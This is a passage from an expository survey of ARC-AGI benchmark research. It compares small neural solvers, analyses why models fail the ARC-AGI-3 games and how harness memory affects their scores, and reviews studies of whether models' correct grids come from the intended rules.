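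The 24% score without a label is surprisingly high, because the network had neither the demonstrations nor a label when it answered. It presumably identified the puzzle from the test grid's appearance. Grids from one ARC task often share a distinctive layout, which a network trained on the demonstrations could use to work out which rule to apply. TRM's score of zero is not comparable, because Roye-Azar and colleagues removed the labels from a network that had learned to depend on them, while Vakde trained a new network without labels.

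Vakde's result weakens the case for recursion, because a network without it matched TRM. It doesn't show that recursion is useless, since TRM and this transformer differ in many other ways. Some critics objected that training on all the evaluation puzzles together is unrealistic, because a person usually faces one new puzzle at a time. Vakde accepts this objection, and the separate networks in the last row show how much it matters. The public tasks also guided the design, so the score on hidden tasks could be lower.

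### One network for one puzzle

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, trains a separate network on each puzzle, starting from random weights and using no other data. The network has 76,000 parameters, about a hundredth as many as TRM's core. ARC Prize reports that CompressARC solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks and 4% of ARC-AGI-2, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on a consumer graphics card.

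Its training looks for the shortest description of the puzzle:

total length = bits needed to describe the network and its internal code + bits needed to correct its errors on the known grids

Each output in the mirror puzzle has nine cells, each in one of ten colours, so spelling it out takes about 30 bits. The two known outputs take about 60, and a network that memorised them would save nothing. A network that can express "flip the input" in fewer than 60 bits gives a shorter description, and the same rule also produces the missing test output.

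DreamCoder applies the same preference when it looks for a program. Taking the negative logarithm of its product of two probabilities gives a sum of two lengths, one for the errors and one for the program. But DreamCoder has to search by trying separate programs, while CompressARC adjusts its weights a little at a time in whatever direction shortens the description.

CompressARC's design, however, includes some of the core knowledge about geometry that other systems learn from transformed examples. Vakde describes its network as equivariant, which means that certain changes to the input, such as a rotation, produce the corresponding change in the output. In Chollet's terms, CompressARC has very little experience but relies on priors.

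Vakde's transformer also scored 20% when each puzzle had its own network. The two systems are too different for the match to mean much by itself, but both results suggest that a puzzle's own demonstrations are enough to solve roughly a fifth of these tasks. Training on the other puzzles raised Vakde's score to 44%, presumably because many puzzles share concepts such as symmetry and containment. Chollet and colleagues designed the public training tasks to expose solvers to all the core knowledge the test assumes.

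### Grids as pictures

VARC, which Hu and colleagues presented in *ARC-AGI is a Vision Problem!* (2025), also learns to solve the puzzles without language. It places each grid on a canvas as an image and predicts the output as another image. *Solving ARC with a Vision Transformer* (2025), which describes one reader's attempt to rebuild VARC, calls the approach contrarian because language-model systems dominated the leaderboard even though the puzzles are obviously visual.

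Vision-language models usually did worse when they had to apply a rule to images instead of text, but this seems to result from their training rather than a general weakness of images. They learned to process images mostly from ordinary pictures, where the exact position of a single coloured square rarely matters. A network trained on grids from the start can learn to keep track of every cell.

### What the designs have in common

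| System | Learned from text | Puzzles used in training | Where the rule is stored | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues | yes | artificial and real | adapter | 53% | no score |
| NVARC | yes | 104,539, mostly artificial | adapter | no score | 24% |
| TRM | no | real, with many transformed copies | puzzle label | 45% | 8% |
| Vakde's transformer | no | about 1,000 | puzzle label | 44% | 7% |
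| CompressARC | no | only the one it solves | whole network | 20% | 4% |

The scores come from different sets of tasks, so small differences between them mean little. All five systems adjust some of their weights to fit the demonstrations, and none writes the rule in a form a person could read. All except CompressARC also learn from other puzzles, and they use rotations, reflections and colour swaps to enlarge the training data and to choose an answer by voting.

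The transformations build in the designer's knowledge that rotating a puzzle or swapping red for blue leaves it essentially the same. People know this without practice, but these networks need to see hundreds of copies to learn it. Vakde dislikes the transformations for this reason and wants to remove them.

The three systems without text show that a network can infer many of these rules without knowing language. Vakde's transformer solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, compared with 5% for GPT-4o, which had learned from a vast amount of text. On ARC-AGI-2, a network of 76 million parameters trained from scratch scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard in 2026. Nguyen and Trinh's best single run with NVARC's model, which is about 50 times as large, scored 34.86%. Earlier ARC-AGI-2 results had favoured language models, with NVARC scoring 24% and TRM and Vakde's transformer 7–8%.

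These results fit the evidence from people with aphasia, who could still infer rules after losing most of their language. But the results don't show that text is useless to a machine. The systems that score above 85% on ARC-AGI-2 and have published their methods in some detail, such as Frieder's, start from language models and write programs, a skill the models learned from text. The small networks also depend on human knowledge, because people designed the puzzles they train on to illustrate particular concepts.

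### Instructions and other kinds of problem

A person who hears "flip it from left to right" can solve the mirror puzzle without any demonstrations. The networks trained only on grids can't use this hint, because their input consists of colours and a few markers. NVARC's model, which began as a language model, can't use it either, because the team removed all the words from its vocabulary. The team gave up the main advantage of a language model, that people can tell it what to do, for speed and accuracy on one kind of puzzle.

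Test-time training does work outside grids. Akyürek and colleagues tried it on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult language and logic tasks. With ten examples of each task, it raised a model's accuracy from 50.5% to 57.8%. A few tasks improved by 20 to 50 points, including one in which the model must close a sequence of brackets in the right order. A single adapter shared by all the tasks worked better than separate ones, the opposite of the result on ARC. These tasks may have more in common with each other than ARC puzzles do.

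Networks built on the recursive designs, HRM and TRM, can also learn to solve hard Sudokus and mazes, but a network that has learned Sudoku still has to train on grid tasks before it can solve them. According to the blog post *$1,500 to train a frontier AI model from scratch*, the company Sapient Intelligence has trained HRM-Text, a language model with 1.15 billion parameters, for about $1,500. It got 84.5% on a set of school mathematics problems. If HRM-Text uses the loops of the original HRM, as its name implies, the design can handle language too, but the model still had to learn language from text, like other language models.

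All these methods need solved examples of the task. The ARC-AGI-3 games provide none, so there is no demonstration to hold out and no correct output to train on. Frieder's system for the games doesn't train its weights on them, and has to learn what each key does by pressing it.

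## Puzzles with no instructions, and the role of memory

Players of the ARC-AGI-3 games have to gather evidence by acting. People and AI systems both start with the available actions and a prompt that tells them to win. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the games require players to explore, model how the game works, set a goal, and plan how to reach it.

### The first level of ls20

The opening screen of the public game ls20 shows a maze of square tiles. The maze contains a blue and orange square, a small white and grey plus, and a black box with a blue shape inside. A yellow bar, three red squares and a larger blue shape are around the edge. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* describes an AI agent's first move. The agent presses the up key, the blue and orange square moves up one tile, and the yellow bar gets shorter. By exploring in this way, the agent learns which object it controls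 and that it has a limited number of moves.

When the player steps on the plus, the larger blue shape at the edge changes. Modelling means working out that one affects the other, even though they are far apart on the screen. The black box isn't labelled as the target, but the player can guess that it is because the shape inside it matches the one at the edge, except in size and orientation. A sensible goal is to use the plus until the shapes match and then enter the box. Planning means finding a short route to the plus and then to the box before the yellow bar runs out.

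Either a quarter turn or a mirror flip would make the two shapes match. The red shape in the mirror puzzle was ambiguous in a similar way, but the green shape resolved it. In ls20, the player has to step on the plus and look to find out which is right.

The first level of ls20 is a tutorial, and a player pressing keys at random would win it about once in 355 tries. Later levels add new rules and combine them with the old ones. Six of the 13 people who tried the game finished all seven levels.

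The human baseline for scoring a level is the median number of actions taken by people who completed it. ARC Prize first used the second-best player's count, but switched to the median after finding a game in which one unlucky early choice made the lowest count impossible to match, however well the person played afterwards. In official runs, a model must stop once it has used five times the median number of actions on a level, so any level it completes earns at least 4%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, presumably because many people didn't finish them.

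### What went wrong in 160 replays

In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on these games and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 of their replays. The foundation wrote a correct strategy for each game, used coding agents to compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. Three kinds of failure recurred:

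- **Seeing an effect but not its use.** In cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a target pattern. By its sixth move, Opus had seen one key turn the container and another apply the paint, but it never combined the two. This was the most common kind of failure.
- **Mistaking the game for another one.** GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as Breakout, an arcade game in which a paddle bounces a ball at bricks. In other games, the models thought they were playing Tetris, Frogger or Pong, and wasted moves testing rules that didn't apply.
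- **Winning a level without learning the game.** Opus cleared the first level of ka59 in 37 moves while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The level was forgiving enough for this to work. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

When the models mistook one game for another, pattern recognition hurt their performance, because they assumed a whole set of wrong rules from a superficial resemblance. Opus tended to settle quickly on one theory, often a wrong one, while GPT-5.5 considered more ideas but had trouble committing to any of them. In ar25, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect that the game depends on, then went back to considering Tetris and the Tower of Hanoi.

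GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the scored runs, so the foundation studied the model in a separate mode, asking it for more explicit descriptions. The model may have played somewhat differently there than in the scored runs.

### What the model remembers between moves

OpenAI examined GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts and found that what looks like poor reasoning in the replays may have another cause. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning, so the model could see its past moves and the brief replies that went with them, but not the plans behind them. It had to work out the game again on every turn.

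The harness also dropped the oldest turns once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A 64×64 board takes about 4,160 characters, so the history could hold at most about 42 boards. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) gives totals for the public games that imply a human baseline of about 93 actions per level. A model could therefore lose the start of a level well before a typical player would have finished it.

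In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model can keep a discovery by repeating it in its visible replies. GPT-6 Astra did this in a compact notation of its own. In the game s5i5, which has coloured mechanisms of adjustable length, it wrote the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are colours. Other notes listed the coordinates of each control, or the player's position and the direction it was facing. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but Astra's were denser and more precise.

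Astra's best score was 62.7% with only these notes and 99.9% with the provider adapter. The adapter preserves the model's earlier reasoning in a form that outsiders can't read. It also replaces old turns with a summary, a process called compaction, when the conversation gets too long.

Preserved reasoning can't fully explain the higher score. The adapter raised Astra's score by more than 60 points even with reasoning effort set to "none", a setting that should leave the model little or no private reasoning to preserve. The summaries probably accounted for much of that gain.

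In *When the Harness Decides Success*, Lencevicius (2026) tried to separate these effects for another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, by changing one part of the harness at a time. The scores are averages over four games.

| Old turns | Invitation to take notes | Earlier reasoning sent back | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped (standard harness) | yes | no | 9.2% |
| Summarised | yes | no | 63.1% |
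| Summarised | no | no | 36.3% |
| Summarised (provider adapter) | no | yes | 71.8% |

Summaries alone closed 86% of the gap between the two harnesses. The exact figure is unreliable, because Lencevicius counted only one run per game in each set-up and chose games where the adapter was known to help a lot. Two runs of the same game in the standard harness scored 58% and 18%. But two of the four games rose from under 20% to 100% when turns were summarized instead of dropped, a much larger difference than the one between those two runs.

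Lencevicius also ran a simpler experiment to find out when forgetting matters. A model saw a fact early in a task and later had to choose it from ten options. When the harness had dropped the fact but the model could look it up again, GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost model, was right every time. When it couldn't look the fact up, it was right in 7.5% of cases, about the same as guessing. Inviting it to take notes raised its accuracy only to 28.5%. The model used the fact whenever it was in the notes, but that happened in only about a fifth of cases, perhaps because the model couldn't predict what it would need later.

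The games fall between these two conditions. A player who forgets what a key does can usually press it again, but this uses up an action, and the squared scoring formula heavily penalizes wasted actions.

### Which set-up is fair?

OpenAI argues that a benchmark score always reflects the settings as well as the model, and that testers should use the same settings as OpenAI's customers. It trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and they keep that reasoning in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On the public games, retained reasoning and compaction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% and reduced its output to a sixth of the earlier amount.

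The foundation had kept special harnesses out of its official scores because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not the ingenuity of the people who built software around it. In its view, a future general intelligence should not need such help. In his reply to OpenAI, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet said that harnesses built for the benchmark are not allowed, but general settings that any customer can use are. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but considered this acceptable if they report the settings and the cost.

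The Decoder's headline compares scores from different sets of games, so the comparison isn't valid. GPT-5.6 scored 38.3% on the public games, while Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the semi-private ones, which are harder. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people. The human players had no notepad, but they could remember their earlier thoughts as they played. The standard harness therefore tests a skill people didn't need, deciding what to write down before forgetting everything else. For comparing models with each other, the standard harness has the advantage of giving every model the same conditions, while adapters differ between companies and outsiders can't inspect what they preserve.

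### Is perception the real obstacle?

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* offers a different diagnosis, that models fail mainly because they can't see the board properly. In its main experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro played the first level of ls20 with four kinds of input:

| What the model received | Actions |
|---|---|
| The board as raw numbers | 200–300, without finishing |
| A picture of the board | 12–24 |
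| A picture and a description of its parts | 12 |
| The same, with the ability to run Python | 6 |

The model played only once with each input, so luck could have affected any of these results. The last result is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the level, which puts the player six steps from the plus. If the player has to step on the plus first, getting there would use all six actions, leaving none to reach the box.

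In a second test, on a harder level, the model used up its actions when it had only screenshots but finished in six actions when it also had a written briefing. The briefing explained what the objects did and how the rules worked, so it provided an understanding of the game as well as a clearer view of it. The paper's term for the underlying problem, "perceptual misinduction", covers wrong beliefs about what an object does. A player can see every cell correctly and still hold such a belief. In cd82, Opus saw both effects but didn't work out how to use them.

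Sarbloh, the system described in the paper, tries to keep these two problems separate. Ordinary code measures distances and finds matching shapes, and the system gives these results to the model as facts. It presents an object's role as a guess, along with an action that would test it. This caution is justified, because on games not used in the system's design, the code found the player's character in 6 of 14 games and correctly predicted the effects of the keys in only 1 of 16.

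Adding a lasting memory for goals, plans and findings raised Sarbloh's score on the hidden games of the offline contest from 6.06 to 10.98. A version that added the full perception software and also changed the memory reached 16.53, Sarbloh's best score, so perception and memory may have mattered about equally. The system cleared 143 of the 183 public levels without the briefing and 138 in a later run with it. The two runs differed in other ways, but they don't suggest that the briefing decides which levels the model can finish.

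*ARC-AGI-3* takes the opposite view, that perception is not what limits the models. It cites a harness from Duke University that let Claude Opus 4.6 search and process its action history with Python. The harness raised the model's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87, but on another game, bp35, the model scored zero with and without it. The paper infers that the model could see the board well enough, since it could win when it had the right strategy.

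The tr87 result shows that the format doesn't make success impossible, but code that searches past boards can also help a model find objects, so the harness may have improved perception too. The foundation concludes that success with such harnesses doesn't carry over to unseen games. tr87 fits that conclusion poorly, because it was not one of the three games the researchers had built their harnesses for.

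Other evidence is mixed. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1*, the first winners in the offline contest credited their gains to images and better models, and found that hand-built tools made the model worse. This supports giving models images but not adding perception software. GPT-6 Astra scored close to 100% in a harness that passes the board as text, so perception of raw grids can't be what limits the strongest models, though it may still limit weaker ones.

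### Testing rules against the recorded game

Several systems have the model write the rules of the game as a program and check it against everything that has happened so far, which requires no further actions in the game. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that its agent moved away from a prose-only memory because summaries lose information and a computer can't run a rule written in prose against the record.

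Tycho, the system of Lehmann and colleagues, represents a game's rules as a Python program with four parts. The first sets up the state of a level from its first screen, the second changes that state when the player acts, the third draws the resulting board, and the fourth decides whether the level is won, lost or still going. Tycho replays the recorded actions through the program and compares each predicted board with the real one. Any difference means the rules are wrong somewhere. Once the boards match, the agent can use the program to search for a winning sequence of moves before making any of them.

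The program also has to keep track of things the current board doesn't show. In tu93, a maze game, a bar of 64 cells shows how much of a hidden move budget *M* is left. After *n* moves, its length is

lit cells = round(64 × (*M* − *n*) / *M*)

After one move the bar has 63 lit cells, which fits any budget from 43 to 127. After two moves it has 61, which narrows the range to between 43 and 51. The true budget is 50. No single screen shows the budget this precisely, so the player has to combine several screens and remember how many moves it has made.

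Retrodict, by Ryan Brown, works on a similar principle. It records every frame, and a proposed rule must reproduce the recorded history before the agent can act on it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Retrodict at 99.9% on the public games for $654, and Tycho with Claude Opus 5 at 100.0% for $2,986. This kind of check would probably have exposed Opus 4.7's mistake in ka59, because a program in which clicks teleport the character would have predicted the wrong boards.

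GPT-6 Astra wrote similar programs when it had a code tool. ARC Prize ran it in the harness from *PRO-LONG* (2026), which adds every observation, action and outcome to a log that the model can search with code. For tu93, Astra first wrote a program to find its way through the maze, then one for combat, one for moving patrols, and one that compared its predictions with what it saw.

A program that accurately reproduces a game's past can still be useless for winning, because it can predict how every object moves without identifying the goal. Lehmann and colleagues compared four ways of using Tycho with Claude Opus 4.8. The agent scored 88.49% when it decided for itself when to ask for a program modeling the game, and 83.07% when the system automatically repaired every faulty program, even though the repairs made the programs much more accurate. Each version had only one run, so the five-point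 difference could be chance, but the extra accuracy didn't bring a large improvement.

In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Rodionov (2026) compared four agents, from one that reasoned only in text to one whose program had to reproduce the record exactly, and found more support for strict checking. According to Lehmann and colleagues, the strictest agent came first in all four comparisons but also used the most resources.

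The leading models no longer need these programs to succeed on the public games. In an updated study with GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, every version of Tycho averaged at least 98.68%, including the one that built no program. The GPT-6.2 models still used fewer actions when they wrote the rules as a program. The Claude models built one only when the system made them, and they used fewer actions when the system repaired their programs automatically. The cost of a perfect score had fallen to about $31 with GPT-6.2 Sol.

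Tycho also clears the model's conversation after every level, keeping only files such as summaries, notes and the program itself. Its perfect scores show that a model doesn't need all its reasoning from earlier levels, as long as it keeps what it has learned.

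## Whether correct answers come from the intended rule

A solver can get a grid right by following a rule the puzzle's designer didn't intend, such as swapping the outer columns in the mirror puzzle. Its performance then overstates its competence, meaning its ability to find and use the intended idea. Performance can also understate competence, if the solver finds the idea but applies it badly. *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks* (2026) points out that benchmarks like ARC supply the correct outputs but not the rules, which makes it hard to tell whether a model learned the intended logic.

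In an early test of GPT-4, more than half of the correct answers came from faulty reasoning. Lee, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave the model 100 ARC tasks five times and checked its reasoning as well as its answers. On average, it solved 10.2% of the tasks, but only 4.0% of the tasks with sound reasoning.

### Asking for the rule as well as the grid

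Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues did a larger check on three reasoning models in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They gave o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 the 480 ConceptARC test inputs, with one attempt at each, and asked for the output grid and the rule in words. The researchers then graded every rule from o3, and those the other two gave when they could run Python code, as one of three kinds:

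- **intended**, if it captured the idea the puzzle was built around;
- **unintended**, if it fitted the demonstrations but relied on something else;
- **incorrect**, if it did not fit the demonstrations.

Grading takes judgment. When four graders independently classified the same 192 rules, any two of them agreed about 85% of the time.

With grids as text, o3 got 77.1% of the outputs right without Python and 75.6% with it. People got 73% right on their first attempt (the 91% in the earlier comparison allowed three guesses). But 32% of o3's correct grids without Python, and about 27% with it, came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's.

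In one task, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Claude stated that rule, while Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. Gemini's rule uses colour numbers, which are arbitrary labels. It fits the demonstrations but gave the wrong grid for the test input. In another task, the solver has to return the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the rarest colours, sort them by number and return the second smallest, which gave the right answer. The intended rule and Claude's both give 5 for a row coded 2 5 8, but for a row coded 5 2 8, the intended rule gives 2 and Claude's still gives 5.

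Other unintended rules did not involve numbers. To find the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping ones, Claude looked for the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding rectangle. In a task where a cyan line belongs either along the top or down the right side, o3 chose by checking whether the grid already contained a cyan cell. Even a meaningless rule would be right about half the time in that task, because only two answers are plausible.

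Some of the grades are debatable. Gemini decided which cells lay outside a shape by checking whether the neighbouring black area connected to the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues count this as a stand-in for the real concept, but connection to the edge is close to a definition of "outside".

The human figure of 7% is also uncertain, because the rule was missing or too unclear to grade for about 19% of people's correct grids. About 9% of the gradable rules were unintended or incorrect. If every ungraded rule were also unintended or incorrect, the share across all correct grids would be 26%. That extreme is unlikely, but the true gap between people and o3 could be much smaller than the difference between people's 7% and o3's 27%.

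The distinction still matters because a model that uses an unintended rule risks producing the wrong grid. The published percentages imply that o3 (with Python) produced the right grid 264 times out of 275 when it stated the intended rule, but only 76 times out of 137 when it stated an unintended rule that fitted the demonstrations. Part of this difference is to be expected, because the designers' rule determines which grid counts as right.

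A model's stated rule might not be the one it used. The rule matched the model's grid in more than 90% of cases, which is reasonable evidence that the model used it, but a model could also work out the grid first and describe it afterwards. Whether a model uses the intended idea on a particular puzzle is also partly a matter of chance. When the researchers ran 48 inputs three times, only about 55% got the same grade for the rule every time, though each model's overall rates barely changed.

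### Images reverse the error

When the models received the grids as images, their scores understated what they had worked out. This table gives the results with Python. The intended-rule figures for text input were calculated from the study's breakdown of right and wrong grids.

| | Text: correct grids | Text: intended rules | Images: correct grids | Images: intended rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
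| o3 | 75.6% | 57% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 58% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

With images, o3 produced less than half as many correct grids as it did with text, but about 70% as many intended rules. Without Python, it produced correct grids for only 5.6% of inputs but found the intended rule for about 30%. Models often found the right idea but got the grid's size wrong or put a shape slightly out of place.

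With text, the models applied rules fairly reliably, so an unintended rule could still produce a correct grid and raise the score. With images, they lost points by misapplying intended rules. Claude fits this pattern less well, because even with text it stated the intended rule slightly more often than it produced the right grid. It stated the intended rule as often as o3 did, although o3 scored 20 points higher on grids. About 20 of Claude's wrong grids were wrong only in their layout, which explains some of the gap but not most of it.

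### Replacing the digits with symbols

A rule that depends on colour numbers should fail when the numbers are removed. In a preliminary test, Beger and colleagues replaced each digit with a symbol, such as an exclamation mark for 0 and a question mark for 1. They ran GPT-5.2 twice on the public evaluation tasks at medium effort.

| | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2%, 80.8% | 63.2%, 67.1% |
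| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5%, 23.5% | 16.8%, 13.5% |

The researchers conclude that models have overfitted to the usual digits through training on ARC tasks, and may be using numerical shortcuts. The drop is too large and consistent to be chance, but it could have other causes. A tokeniser may merge runs of punctuation, and models have trained much less on punctuation marks used as data. Shuffling which digit stands for which colour would be a better test, because it would break any rules based on the numbers without changing the format. GPT-5.2 also kept more than four fifths of its ARC-AGI-1 score, so most of its performance there did not depend on digits.

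### Five uses of one rule

One way to check whether a model's correct answers come from the intended rule is to ask it to state the rule. Another is to test what else it can do with the rule. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why a test that works for people may not work for a model. An exam can ask only a few of the possible questions about a concept, but it works for people because they misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, and good questions catch those misunderstandings.

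In their formal version, *f*\* is the correct interpretation of a concept and *F* is the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A keystone is a minimal set of questions *S* such that

if *f* is in *F* and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*

The guarantee covers only interpretations in *F*. A model may interpret a concept in a way no person would, answer every question in *S* correctly and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding. The seven models they tested, all now old, defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example of the concept, and 40% of the time when asked to edit one. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then wrote lines that did not rhyme.

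Beger, Ryan Yi and Mitchell adapted this idea to ARC in *PotARCin*. For each puzzle, the model sees the demonstrations and has to use the rule in five ways, here illustrated with the mirror puzzle:

1. *Define.* Write a Python program for the rule, such as the two lines that reverse each row.
2. *Classify.* Decide which of five new input and output pairs follow the rule. A half turn should be rejected, and all five judgments must be right.
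3. *Generate.* Make up a new grid and its mirror image.
4. *Edit.* Repair a pair that contains an error, without changing too much of it.
5. *Invert.* Given an output, find an input that would produce it.

Answers can be marked automatically because each puzzle has two programs, a generator that produces new pairs following the rule and a verifier that computes the correct output for any input. To mark an inversion, for example, the verifier checks that the model's proposed input produces the given output, so any valid input is accepted. The wrong pairs include people's real mistakes and the output of deliberately damaged verifiers.

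The researchers tested five models on the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and on P-ARC, a set of 50 new handmade puzzles. Full-task accuracy is the share of puzzles on which a model passed all five uses.

| | ARC-AGI-1: output grid | ARC-AGI-1: all five uses | Expected if independent | P-ARC: output grid | P-ARC: all five uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 40.0% | 45% | 4% |
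| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 30.2% | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 34.0% | 31% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 8.1% | 24% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 20.1% | 17% | 2% |

Models with similar scores on ordinary grids could differ greatly on the five uses. Gemini and Claude were less than two points apart on grids but more than 20 points apart on full-task accuracy. Kimi scored lowest on grids but had nearly twice MiniMax's full-task accuracy.

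### Five tests are harder than one

Some of the drop is arithmetic. A model that passes each of five tests 80% of the time, independently, passes all five only 33% of the time. For GPT-5.4 the calculation is

0.736 × 0.838 × 0.772 × 0.840 × 0.851 = 0.340

Every model beat this baseline, because a model that passes one use of an easy puzzle tends to pass the others too. A model's full-task score can't be higher than its score on its weakest use, which for Gemini was 75.9%. Gemini's full-task score was 58.2%, about halfway between that maximum and the baseline.

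Beger, Yi and Mitchell therefore tried to separate inconsistency across uses from plain unreliability. They took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed every test and repeated the tests ten times. Testing five different uses once exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, while testing a single use five times did so in 20.2%. The difference is small but statistically significant, and it depends heavily on the generation test. Without that test, the figures are 15.0% and 14.4%. On this evidence, most of GPT-5.4's failures across uses are the kind that also appear when it repeats the same use.

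Models are also at a disadvantage because each use starts a new conversation, so they have to infer the rule again from the demonstrations. A person who has worked out the mirror rule would normally remember it when asked to repair a broken example. A model that passes one use and fails the next may have found the rule the first time and missed it the second, as the ConceptARC models often did on repeated runs. Giving a model its own stated rule before the other four uses would test more directly whether it can use a rule it has.

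The same doubt applies to the paper's claim that models often contradict a rule they have correctly written down. The researchers compared each model's program with its answers in the classification, generation and inversion tests. When the program was correct but the test answer was wrong, the answer agreed with the program in only 21.1% of cases on ARC-AGI-1 and 17.1% on P-ARC.

But a correct program and a wrong answer should seldom agree. They can agree if the program fails on a new grid, since a program counted as correct here if it passed just the demonstrations and the original test input. They can also agree if a model's made-up pair follows the rule but is marked wrong for copying a demonstration. The share of correct programs that were followed by a wrong answer is more informative. The published counts put it at about 9% on ARC-AGI-1 and 24% on P-ARC. Most of these wrong answers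 are real lapses, and 24% is a lot, but these rates suggest a much milder problem than 21% agreement does.

### What the new puzzles add

The full-task scores of 1–8% on P-ARC are the most damaging results in the study, because models can't have seen these puzzles in training. They are also hard to interpret, because the models' grid scores fell steeply too, so the puzzles may just be harder. The researchers estimate that P-ARC falls between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in difficulty, but they did not test it on outside volunteers. They kept a puzzle if at least one team member other than its author could solve it.

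Models were especially poor at spotting human mistakes. On P-ARC, they accepted between 47% and 71% of the wrong outputs that people had made or designed, usually a far higher share than for machine-made errors. Human mistakes often come from a related but incorrect reading of the rule, so a solver has to know the rule precisely to reject them. The weaker models' overall classification scores on P-ARC are not very informative, because Gemini's 19% and MiniMax's 14% are close to the 16% a model would get by rejecting every pair.

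The study did not test people on all five uses, so there is no human score to compare with these. On the ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, the average person gets about 60% of the output grids right on the first attempt. Gemini's 58.2% for all five uses may therefore match or exceed what an average person would score.

### Whose rule is the right one?

Several rules can fit the same demonstrations, as in the border puzzle. Beger and colleagues do not call unintended rules mistakes, and they say unfamiliar ways of reasoning can be useful, for example in finding patterns in proteins. They prefer the intended rules because people can follow them and because those rules are more likely to carry over to new situations.

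One argument for the intended rule is that it is the simplest, given the core knowledge that the puzzles assume. This is a good reason to reject a rule with a separate case for every demonstration, but a weaker reason to reject "return the second smallest number", which is about as simple as "return the middle colour" to a solver given digits. People in the ConceptARC study saw pictures, and the researchers acknowledge that people might take similar shortcuts if they had to work from digits.

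Benchmark designers can also disagree about how far a rule extends. In one ARC puzzle, every grid is 3×3 and the position of a grey cell determines the colour of its row. One existing generator extends the rule to wider grids by dividing each row into three regions, a division that a solver has no reason to infer. When Beger, Yi and Mitchell tested the models' programs on puzzles extended in such ways, the share that passed fell to about 3%, so they used a generator that stays closer to the demonstrations. In *ARCANA* (2026), another set of grid puzzles, the designers settle ambiguity themselves by aiming for a single rule per task and rejecting every other output.

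People also adopt rules that the designers did not intend. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, tried to reconstruct the rules behind wrong answers to ARC-AGI-1. A language model proposed small edits to a correct program for each puzzle, and the researchers kept an edited program if it reproduced the wrong answer. They found such a program for about half of people's errors, after excluding likely slips such as misplaced clicks.

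In one puzzle, the solver must colour the odd shape red and the others blue. The most common wrong answer matched a program that coloured the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two demonstrations but not the third. People's wrong rules were simpler than the correct ones, and about 21% of them fitted some of the demonstrations but not all. The models made similar errors. When GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, reasoned for less time, its wrong rules became even simpler. LeGris and colleagues compare this to satisficing, or settling for an answer that seems good enough.

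LeGris and colleagues attributed a much smaller share of wrong answers to unintended rules that fit every demonstration than the ConceptARC study did. They found such rules behind only 1.7% of the human errors they could explain, and 6.7% of those of Qwen3.5-27B. In the ConceptARC study, 52% of o3's wrong grids came with such a rule. The puzzles and models differ, but the method probably matters too. LeGris and colleagues searched only for programs close to the correct one, and their edits could shorten a program but not lengthen it, so they would miss elaborate rules like Gemini's sorting by size and colour. A study of wrong answers also can't show how often people reach the correct grid through an unintended rule.

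### Stronger models

Neither study by Beger and colleagues includes GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5, and most of the models in *PotARCin* ran at low reasoning effort. Effort clearly matters there, since Claude Opus 4.6's full-task accuracy fell from 37.6% to 21.8% without its thinking budget.

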